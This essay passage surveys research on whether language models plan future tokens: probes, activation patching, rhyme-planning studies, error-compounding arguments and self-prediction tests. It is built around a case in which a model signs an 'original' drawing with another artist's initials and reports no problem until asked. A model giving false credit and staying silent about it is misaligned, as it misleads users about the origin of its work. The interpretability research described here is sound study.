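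In an experiment by Antje Meyer, which Ferreira and Swets describe, Dutch speakers produced simple sentences while hearing distracting words. A word related in meaning to either the subject or the object delayed the start of the sentence, but a word related in sound did so only if it resembled the subject. The speakers apparently had the meanings of both nouns in mind before they began, but the sound of only the subject.

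Knowing the purpose of a piece of work also helps people avoid mistakes that conflict with it. The tenant can still get her deposit back if her letter has the wrong year on it, but Stark's initials conflict with the user's main request, for an original drawing. An illustrator who kept that request in mind might easily misdate the drawing, but would be much less likely to sign it with another artist's initials.

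Levelt found that speakers generally break off as soon as they notice trouble, sometimes in the middle of the wrong word. One speaker began to say "yellow" but switched to "orange" after the first syllable. Speakers don't always do this, as the uncorrected colours show, but in the signature case the model finished the initials, ended its reply and mentioned no problem until the user asked.

So the sceptic can replace premise 4 with the more realistic standard that people who reason about what they produce keep its purpose in mind, and usually stop when they notice they are working against it. The tenant meets this standard despite getting the year wrong. Whether the model does depends partly on whether the word "original" still influenced its choice of tokens at the last wave, and experiments on human speakers can't answer that.

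## Writing one token at a time and what it rules out

People who defend the model often reply that it writes one token at a time. While it is drawing the mast, it can't inspect the initials because they don't exist yet. This explains only some failures of foresight.

### A 30% chance of initials

If x is the user's request and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the model gives the whole reply the probability

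P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor comes from one forward pass. The 0.19 for the end of the boat was the product of the last four factors.

Now take some new invented numbers, which cover every boat the model might draw for this user. In 40% of runs it starts a boat in Stark's style, and it adds "jgs" to 60% of those. In the other runs it draws some other boat and adds "jgs" to 10%. Overall, the initials appear in

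0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

or 30% of runs. Before the first token, there is no settled fact about whether this particular drawing will have initials. Even someone who knew everything about the network could only say that the chance is 30%. If the hull comes out in Stark's style, the best forecast rises to 60%, and once "j" is on the page it is close to certainty.

The uncertainty comes from sampling. When the temperature is close to zero, the request practically determines the whole boat, so there is something to foresee, although working it out might take as much computation as drawing it. Sampling software usually generates its random numbers with a formula, which may also fix the outcome in advance, but the network has no access to those numbers.

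So it is unfair to expect the model to have known it would write the initials, but that objection doesn't apply to expecting it to judge in advance whether writing them would be a mistake. An illustrator who absent-mindedly copies other people's signatures onto three drawings in ten can know that doing so would spoil an original, and be careful, even if she can't know whether she will do it today. The network also computes every probability behind the 30%, so a critic can still ask why the chance was not close to zero.

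### Thinking of a number

Guessing games give a clearer example of a model writing without having settled what comes later. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. A person would choose an object, such as a teapot, and answer every question about it. The chatbot only generates answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them too. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which shouldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game that lets students rewind the conversation and sample it again.

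Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the conversation continued with a standard reply saying that it had. Then they asked about a single number, for example whether it was 4. They put each of the ten questions to the model in 200 separate conversations. If a model chooses one number each time and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" have to satisfy

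P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

whichever numbers it prefers. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, so they denied having almost any number they were asked about.

Three models scored fairly close to 1, but that doesn't prove they had chosen a number, because a model that had chosen nothing and answered "yes" a tenth of the time would also score 1. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. It had a strong preference for 7, which it confirmed in about 60% of conversations at T = 1 and about 90% at T = 0.1. A preference like this doesn't require a secret choice, because the network can compute it again from the same text each time someone asks.

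Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions about an object it supposedly had in mind, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on. The lack of a chosen object therefore explains only some of the contradictions.

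More recent products have the same problem. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) describe five games of Bulls and Cows they played against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. As host, ChatGPT had to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits, then report how many digits of each guess were in the right place and how many belonged elsewhere in the number. It claimed to have a number every time, but contradicted itself by the seventh turn in all five games. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. The next guess was 73685, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, in four games it named one that contradicted most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten.

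Kocakir and Ugurdag explain this in much the same way as Jahrens and Martinetz did, by saying that nothing in the system stores a random choice that the model hasn't written down.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof for chatbots that have only the visible conversation to go on. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "ca_", and the player guesses "t". If the secret word is "cat", the host must say yes, and if it is "car", the host must say no. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model gives "yes" the same probability in both and can't be reliably right. (A model that always chose "cat" would escape, because then the text would determine the choice.)

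A model can keep to one secret object by writing it in a private note. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, and Baldelli and colleagues found that a private memory made models consistent. Some services now keep a model's written reasoning from one turn to the next, which also works if the model writes the secret there.

Stark's initials are unlike a secret number, though. The text already contains the word "original" and the half-finished drawing, and the network can work out from these alone that someone else's initials would conflict with the request.

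### Computing something early

The product formula doesn't limit what kind of text a model can write. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a sufficiently good next-token predictor can reproduce any probability distribution over texts. That includes letters by someone who plans every sentence before writing the first word. After any opening, each possible next word has some probability of being the one this person would write, and the model only has to match those probabilities. To do that well, it may have to work out what the letter will say later.

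As described earlier, the hidden states at the mast remain available at every later position. Some descriptions of language models seem to contradict this. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, says that any concepts or strategies exist only within the computation of one step and are "cleared at each step", which would mean that anything the network worked out about Stark at the mast was gone by the last wave. It is harder to explain why the hidden states would contain anything useful for later, since the network's task at each position is to predict only the next token.

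The answer lies in how training assigns credit. The total penalty for a text is the sum of the penalties ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … ℓₙ at its positions. When training adjusts the computation at position i, it follows the gradient

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

where θᵢ stands for the adjustable numbers as the network uses them at position i. (The network uses the same numbers at every position, so training adds these gradients up.) The first term concerns the next token. The others measure how the computation at position i affects predictions further on, so training can reward the network for working something out long before it is needed.

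*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways early hidden states could come to help with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. Suppose the network represents the boat's style at the mast because the style helps it predict the next stroke. If that information later raises the probability of "jgs", it was a breadcrumb. If the network computed the artist's name at the mast, where the name didn't help predict the next stroke, that would be pre-caching.

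To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained some networks in the ordinary way and others "myopically", without the later terms in the gradient. In their first, artificial task, the network read a series of random numbers. It usually had to repeat the current number, but occasionally had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and add the results. The easiest way to do this is to compute each sine when its number arrives, in case a sum comes up later. The ordinary network learned to do this even when sums made up only 1% of the steps, with an error of 0.096. The myopic network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero. Using probes, the researchers also found the sine of each number in the ordinary network's hidden states at that number's position, where it had no immediate use.

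Ordinary text gave a different result. In networks the size of the smallest GPT-2, the average penalty per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't use earlier positions scored 5.33. The earlier hidden states were therefore very useful, but mostly as breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching matters more with scale. Their training texts were only 64 tokens long, much shorter than the boat example. Current chatbots are also far larger than these networks, so we can't infer much about them from the small gap at GPT-2's size. Later experiments have looked for latent plans directly by changing hidden states.

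Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that next-token prediction describes the goal of training, not the computation that training produces. One example is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. To get that one token right, the model tracks how many characters the current line contains.

So a network that writes one token at a time could represent, at the word "original", that other people's initials would be out of place, and use that information three hundred tokens later. Training would reward this only if requests for original drawings in the training text led to fewer borrowed initials than other requests did. The network would learn little about that difference from the first Hugging Face set, in which "Pineapple" and "Acorn" both lead to "jgs".

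### Do mistakes multiply?

LeCun thinks that writing one token at a time is a fatal weakness. According to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*, he showed a slide in September 2025 with the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the length of the answer. With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. For a boat of 300 tokens, the chance is about 5%. The slide called the problem unfixable without a major redesign. In 2026, Brown University reported that he still regarded the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

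The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026) lists three assumptions behind it in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: every token has the same chance of error, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun mentions independence on his slide, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

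Errors probably aren't equally likely or equally serious everywhere. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. They argue that reliability depends mainly on a small number of such key tokens:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate for the others, is close to zero. This combines other people's results, and no one has measured all three quantities together on one benchmark, but it shows how much the prediction depends on the assumptions.

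A model can also recover from an error, for example by correcting a wrong step in a calculation when it leads to a contradiction two lines later. Miranda suggests modelling this as a process that moves between being on track and off track. If a model goes off track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track approaches r / (e + r) as the text gets longer.

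| Assumption, for a text of 300 tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Every token has a 1% chance of an error, with no recovery | 5% chance of a correct text |
| Only 27 key tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance | 76% chance of a correct text |
| A 1% chance of going off track at each token, and a 10% chance of returning | 91% chance of being on track at the end |

The last row is more lenient than the others because it allows mistakes along the way. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. A correction in the middle of a calculation may do no harm, but a stray line leaves a drawing flawed. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues, as LeCun does, that a model can't roll back an early mistake, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. The model can't erase a token the user has already received, but it can add a correction, and in written reasoning it can abandon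 a draft before the user gets an answer.

Errors can also do more damage if each one makes later ones more likely, as in a simple model that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes. For illustration, if the chance of an error starts at 1% and grows by 0.5% of its value with each token, it reaches 4.4% at the 300th token. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots did something similar when they invented facts to support a wrong "Yes" or "No". Still, models now write correct programs that run to thousands of tokens, whereas a constant, irreversible error rate of even 0.1% per token would produce a correct text of 10,000 tokens only about once in 22,000 attempts.

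Compounding errors are a poor explanation for "jgs", because the more accurately the model reproduces one of Stark's boats, the more likely it is to write her initials next.

### Signatures in pictures made all at once

Lensa, a phone app that turns selfies into artistic portraits, works on the whole image at once and still produces unwanted signatures, which suggests that writing in order isn't their main cause. Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?* reports that in December 2022 the artist Lauryn Ipsum posted several of the app's portraits with what she called "the mangled remains of an artist's signature". According to the magazine, these marks didn't come from any one artist. The image model had learned from its training pictures that there is often a scribble in a lower corner, and it produced one.

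Lensa used Stable Diffusion, a model that starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over a series of steps. At every step it can adjust the face and the corner to suit each other, but the scribbles still appeared. A strong pattern in the training data is apparently enough to produce an unwanted signature, whatever order the model works in. The comparison has limits, because an illegible scribble doesn't credit a real person. The image model also couldn't explain the scribble afterwards, so premise 2 of the argument doesn't apply to it.

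Some text models also use diffusion. LLaDA, released in 2025, starts with a reply that is all blanks. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps those with the highest probabilities and blanks out the rest to predict again. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from the same year, also refines its text in stages. A diffusion text model could in principle fill in Stark's initials, "jgs", before the hull, or last, with the request and the entire boat in its input. If it then signed an "original" boat with those initials, left-to-right writing could not be the cause. But if the process involved random choices, there would still be no settled fact about the initials before a run began, so that part of the defenders' reply depends on chance and not on order. To test the effect of order fairly, researchers could train both kinds of model on the same text drawings, ask them for original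 boats and count the borrowed initials.

*JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) proposes a different change, which separates reasoning from writing. One part of the system computes a series of reasoning states, each from the one before, and another part turns them into tokens. An unlucky token therefore can't disturb the reasoning. But in a case like the boat, if the second part wrote "jgs" by chance, the first part would have no information about it and couldn't respond.

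The way a model learns may matter more than the order in which it writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a puzzle like a map with several roads leading out of a town. Given a destination and a list of every link between neighbouring places, the model has to write out the route from the town. Only the first step is hard, because the roads don't branch again. A model could solve the puzzle easily by tracing the road back from the destination.

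Networks trained in the ordinary way failed this puzzle, even on new maps of the same kind as the training maps. During training, the network predicts each place on the route with the correct earlier places in its input. It can get nearly all of them right by looking up the next link, without using the destination, which leaves too little training signal to teach it the first step. Both a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, and Mamba, which has a different design, failed this way. In some settings, Bachmann and Nagarajan overcame the failure by training the network to predict several future tokens without the correct earlier ones as input.

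A similar shortcut may work for text drawings. In the training text, Stark's initials usually appear with her own drawings, so a network can learn to predict the initials from the surrounding strokes. Using the request as well would do little to improve its predictions, unless some training examples included a request for an original drawing and left the initials out.

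## Planning ahead inside the network

Since at least 2023, researchers have looked for information about later tokens in the hidden states of language models. More recent experiments change these states to test for latent plans, mostly while models write rhymes, short sentences and computer programs. These experiments have found some plans, but most are short, and whether a model forms one depends on its size and the task.

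### Reading hidden states and changing them

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has information about "jgs" when it is only halfway up the mast. They could have it draw a thousand boats, save the hidden state h at that point in each one, and record which boats ended up with the initials. They would then train a probe on most of the boats:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here p contains the probe's probabilities for "initials" and "no initials", and training sets the numbers W and b. If the probe predicts whether the remaining boats have initials better than a guess based on how common initials are, the hidden states contain information about the initials, which would be an advance representation.

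The model might still not be using that information. The hidden state halfway up the mast also reflects the strokes so far. If Stark's strokes usually lead to Stark's initials, the probe can learn that connection even if the network doesn't use it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes detected information that models didn't use.

Researchers can intervene to test directly whether the model uses a representation. They change the hidden state at one position, let the model continue, and compare the result with what it writes without the change. They can suppress the representation of one word, add the representation of another, or replace the whole hidden state with one saved from a different text, which is called activation patching. If suppressing the representation of "jgs" at the last wave made the model end its reply there instead of leaving a gap, that representation must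 have contributed to the gap. A large change can disrupt the output regardless of what the changed part represents, so careful researchers also make random or irrelevant changes for comparison.

To suppress a word, researchers first have to find it. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one thing. Researchers therefore train a helper network that translates these numbers into *features*. This is a much longer list, in which most entries are zero at any moment and the others usually correspond to something recognisable, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. In the version that Hanna and Ameisen use,

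z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

turns the input h of one component of the network into features z, and a second formula uses z to approximate that component's output. To suppress a feature, the researchers set its entry in z to zero or below and add the resulting difference to the component's real output.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence of a latent plan comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Picking the most likely token at every step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

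A model could write such a line by improvising, starting with whatever comes naturally and finding a rhyme at the last word. It could also choose a rhyme first and write towards it. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

They traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it and found an important group at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit".

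Next, they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model now tended to end the line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because a comparison with "like a" suits a rabbit but not a habit. The researchers traced the word "like" in the original line back to the "rabbit" features, which had promoted it through features that are active before comparisons.

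They also tested where the plan was by suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" at one token after another. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

Finally, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", but each leads sensibly to its last word.

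The carrot couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a latent plan. The representation of "rabbit" caused the model to write that word later and to choose earlier words that suited it. So a model that writes one token at a time can still choose words to fit one planned for later in the sentence.

How often the model plans ahead is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their helper network may have lacked features for some words, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't settle this, because it measures how well the model follows a plan inserted from outside. The method also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, across poems and other subjects, and they describe their case studies as a biased sample. They present the couplet as proof that the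 mechanism exists, which requires only one good example.

### "An accountant" and other short plans

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. Hanna and Ameisen ran similar tests on five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Their simplest test uses 458 unfinished descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The article "a" is correct far more often than "an". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

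In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they promoted "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying the planning features by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models favoured anyway, so the plan mattered mainly where the more common article would have been wrong.

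Smaller models could sometimes work out an upcoming word but did not fit the earlier words to it. Given a sentence about five dogs, four of which had left, they could work out that one remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Planning across a whole line was much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. As that line neared its end, features that signal this caused the network to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

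The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. These models therefore met the first condition for a latent plan but mostly did not meet the second. The exceptions were mostly short phrases. In a few couplets, for example, a feature for "night" was active just before the model wrote "in the night".

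*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports a similar contrast. The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed their test for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" both favoured "habit". Claude and Gemma both wrote a rhyming line, but only Claude showed signs of having planned it.

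The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and couldn't classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list of subjects and marks by the second item in each entry, which in Python means writing a "1" near the end of the instruction. Features for that "1" were active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the "1", and the program failed its test.

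### Two studies of rhyme that seem to disagree

Two papers tested many more models and reached conclusions that look incompatible. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models and concluded that implicit planning is universal, starting from about one billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that only one, Gemma-3-27B, used information about the rhyme at the line break.

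Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with a *steering vector*. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they collected first lines that ended in each sound and computed

v = 1.5 × (average h for "-ight" lines − average h for "-ing" lines)

They then added the vector v to the hidden state at a single token at the end of a new "-ing" line. In one example, the model originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

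To check whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed a couplet's first line and the last word of its second line, then had the model fill in the gap. Every model still produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, although there was no longer a line to rhyme with. The researchers also steered models at the end of a question, from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart". The models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, before reaching the noun.

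Ma and Rui first found that in the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe at the line break could often predict the word that would end the next line, about eight tokens later. At that distance, probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequency. So these models contain information about an upcoming rhyme that they don't usually contain about other words that far ahead.

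The researchers then used activation patching on two first lines that were identical except that one ended in "fright" and the other in "fear". They saved a hidden state from the "fear" line, inserted it at the same place in the "fright" line, and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". This table gives the share of second lines that switched rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at one position.

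| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Detecting information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B both had information about the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers, mostly through five attention heads, components that copy information from one token position to another. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is very large.

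The two studies mostly agree about what happens at each position. Maar and colleagues steered at both the last word and the line break, and reported the best result for each model. Steering at the last word affected all their models. When they compared the positions, steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors and got the same pattern as with patching. The apparent conflict therefore comes from where the researchers intervened and what they counted as a plan.

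Changing the hidden state at the word "fright" is a little like editing the prompt. It would affect the rhyme even in a model that improvises, because that model has to look back at "fright" when it reaches the end of the next line. If changing the hidden state at the line break redirects the rhyme, that is better evidence of preparation. A line break has no sound of its own, so the network must already have moved information about the rhyme there. Even then, the network might have chosen a sound but not yet a word.

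For the smaller models, the evidence of planning therefore comes mainly from the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test shows that those words make the rhyme more likely, but the preparation may begin late. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that carried much of the rhyme information and usually had an effect only towards the end of the line. That fits the short plans Hanna and Ameisen found.

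*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported finding the planning site from Anthropic's rhyme study in two small models. In one of them, injecting a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. But the injection worked only at the last token before the rhyme word, which is weak evidence of a plan. The paper corrected its claim in July 2026, adding that the same injection at the line break had no effect.

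### Whole replies and long reasoning

Other studies have looked for information about an entire reply in a model's hidden states. For *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states for the user's prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted how long the reply would be, how many steps a maths solution would take, which of four animals a story would feature, and which of five answers the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85, but it fell to about 0.6 when the researchers tested the probe on a different collection of prompts.

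Dong and colleagues call this planning, but they didn't intervene on the hidden states. A request for an essay usually gets a longer reply than a request for a synonym, so a network that represented only the kind of request would still contain a good deal of information about length. The results are good evidence that the network represents features of its reply in advance, including some of the content as well as the length.

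The program in that study always picked the most likely token, so the prompt determined the reply. With sampling, a probe on the prompt could at best estimate how likely each reply was.

A model's hidden states often contain little information about its final answer until it has nearly finished its written reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, applied probes to every token of the reasoning that models wrote for 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which the probe was right more than 90% of the time. On easier questions, such as general knowledge questions, the early hidden states gave a rough indication of the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly work from one step to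 the next without a precise overall plan. A person counting the digits wouldn't know the answer early either, so a model's failure to foresee its answer is compatible with reasoning.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that the range depends on the task. They trained small networks and compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then measured how much the code A for the text so far revealed about the code B for a later choice of token, using the mutual information

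I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

which is zero if knowing one code doesn't help to predict the other. When the networks wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, this quantity fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When they had to write out a route between two points on a map, it stayed high. On short routes, the hidden states contained more information about the second stop than about the first, as they might if the network had worked backwards from the destination.

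Each map also had a second correct route and a dead end. On short routes, the hidden states contained about seven times as much information about the unused correct route as about the dead end. On long routes, they contained about 1.5 times as much. A network can therefore have information about an alternative that never appears in its output, much as Claude had features for "habit" while writing a line about a rabbit. This study didn't change the hidden states, so it can't show that the networks compared the routes.

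Early hidden states can also be poor predictors of what a model will write, even when its output involves no randomness. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models to list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The program always picked the most likely token, so the prompt and the first number determined the whole list. The hidden states were still much less related to numbers far down the list than to the next few.

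The connection grew stronger as the list got longer. For guesses eight tokens ahead, a regression on the hidden states eventually accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues think that prompts written by people leave a model uncertain, and that its plan shifts and then settles as it generates more text. Or later numbers may simply be easier to predict because a model that always picks the most likely token can fall into a repeating pattern. Some of the fit could also be due to chance, since the researchers had only 69 lists for each model and thousands of numbers in each hidden state.

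In a second experiment, the same models continued a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the curve's average was 10, one model's first guess averaged −1.9, and later guesses moved closer to 10. When the model started from a list it had written itself, the first guess averaged 9.4. If Yan and colleagues are right, a hidden state at the start of a reply may reflect a plan that the model later drops. In that case, if a probe found no sign of "jgs" at the user's request, we would still know little about the hidden states at the last wave.

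### Why a signature might go unplanned

None of these studies looked at signatures, but they suggest that a model is likely to plan one when it affects what comes before it. Claude's "rabbit" changed the words before it, and "accountant" requires "an". But the boat's mast, hull and waves can be exactly the same whether or not the initials "jgs" follow them.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a network learns to plan a particular kind of text when planning reduces its training penalty enough to justify the capacity required. If planning raises the probability of the correct word "an" from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty for that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, and sentences like this are extremely common in training text. In the boat, only the gap before the initials depends on them. If planning raised the probability of the gap from 0.40 to 0.50, the penalty would fall from 0.92 to 0.69, but only on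 one token out of about three hundred, in a rare kind of text.

Even that small saving doesn't require the network to start planning at the mast. By the last wave, it has the whole drawing in its input and can work out that boats like this one usually end with a gap and a signature. It could then improvise "jgs" much as Gemma-2-2B improvised "habit". Any earlier information about Stark's style could be a breadcrumb rather than a plan.

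If the model didn't plan the initials, the critic in the signature case would be right that it lacked one kind of foresight, but that lack would be poor evidence that the model wasn't reasoning. An illustrator doesn't need to think about her signature while she draws the mast, because nothing about the mast depends on it.

Even if researchers found a plan for "jgs", the model might not have registered that the letters would give false credit. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the planning features they found seem to represent just the planned word, and the same features are active when the model isn't planning. A feature for "jgs" might likewise represent only three letters that often appear under drawings. To register the problem, the network would have to combine three facts: the letters are someone's initials, initials under a drawing credit that person with it, and the user asked for something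 original. It could have information about each fact at a different position without ever combining them.

Models can also plan mistakes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, researchers asked the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, for a program to compute a certain series of numbers. The model had a plan for a "2" that belonged in the correct formula, but also a competing plan for a minus sign. It followed the second plan and wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct one.

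To test for advance evaluation, researchers would therefore have to examine the request as well as the initials. They could give a model the same finished boat under two requests, one for an original drawing and one for a copy of a drawing by Joan Stark. They would then patch the hidden states for the second request into the first. If the probability of "j" after the gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80, the word "original" had been making the initials less likely, though not enough to prevent them. If the probability stayed at 0.55, the request probably had no influence at that point.

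A rise could still mean either that the network had represented the credit as false, or only that it had learned that initials are less common after the word "original". To tell these apart, the researchers could look for features that are active both here and in quite different cases of false credit, such as a letter signed in someone else's name, and check whether suppressing them makes the false signature more likely in both settings.

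## Whether a model can say in advance what it will write

Looking for latent plans requires access to a network's hidden states, but researchers can test a model's forecasts just by asking it questions.

### Asking about the boat beforehand

In a forecast test, researchers ask a model what its answer to a request would contain. The model must reply without reasoning in writing first, because otherwise it could draft the whole answer and describe the draft. The researchers also give the same model the request itself in a separate conversation and compare its answer with the forecast.

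For example, researchers could ask the model to predict whether its drawing would include an artist's initials if a user requested an original boat. In the invented numbers used earlier, 30% of its boats would include them. A model that always predicted "no initials" would be right 70% of the time without using any information about itself, so a score means little until researchers compare it with the score from always guessing the most common answer.

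A model could also predict initials from general knowledge, since many text drawings end with them. Researchers therefore ask a second model to predict what the first one will write. If the second model does equally well, the first model's predictions are no evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have.

### Llama predicting Llama

The usual version of this test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a model would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The forecast question is what the second character of its response would be, so the right answer is "u". Asking for the whole response wouldn't test forecasting, because the model could ignore that the question is hypothetical and just continue the phrase.

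Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on the same number of examples of a different model's behaviour.

| Model whose answers they tried to predict | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
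|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, it predicted Llama's responses much less accurately than Llama did, and giving it more examples didn't close the gap.

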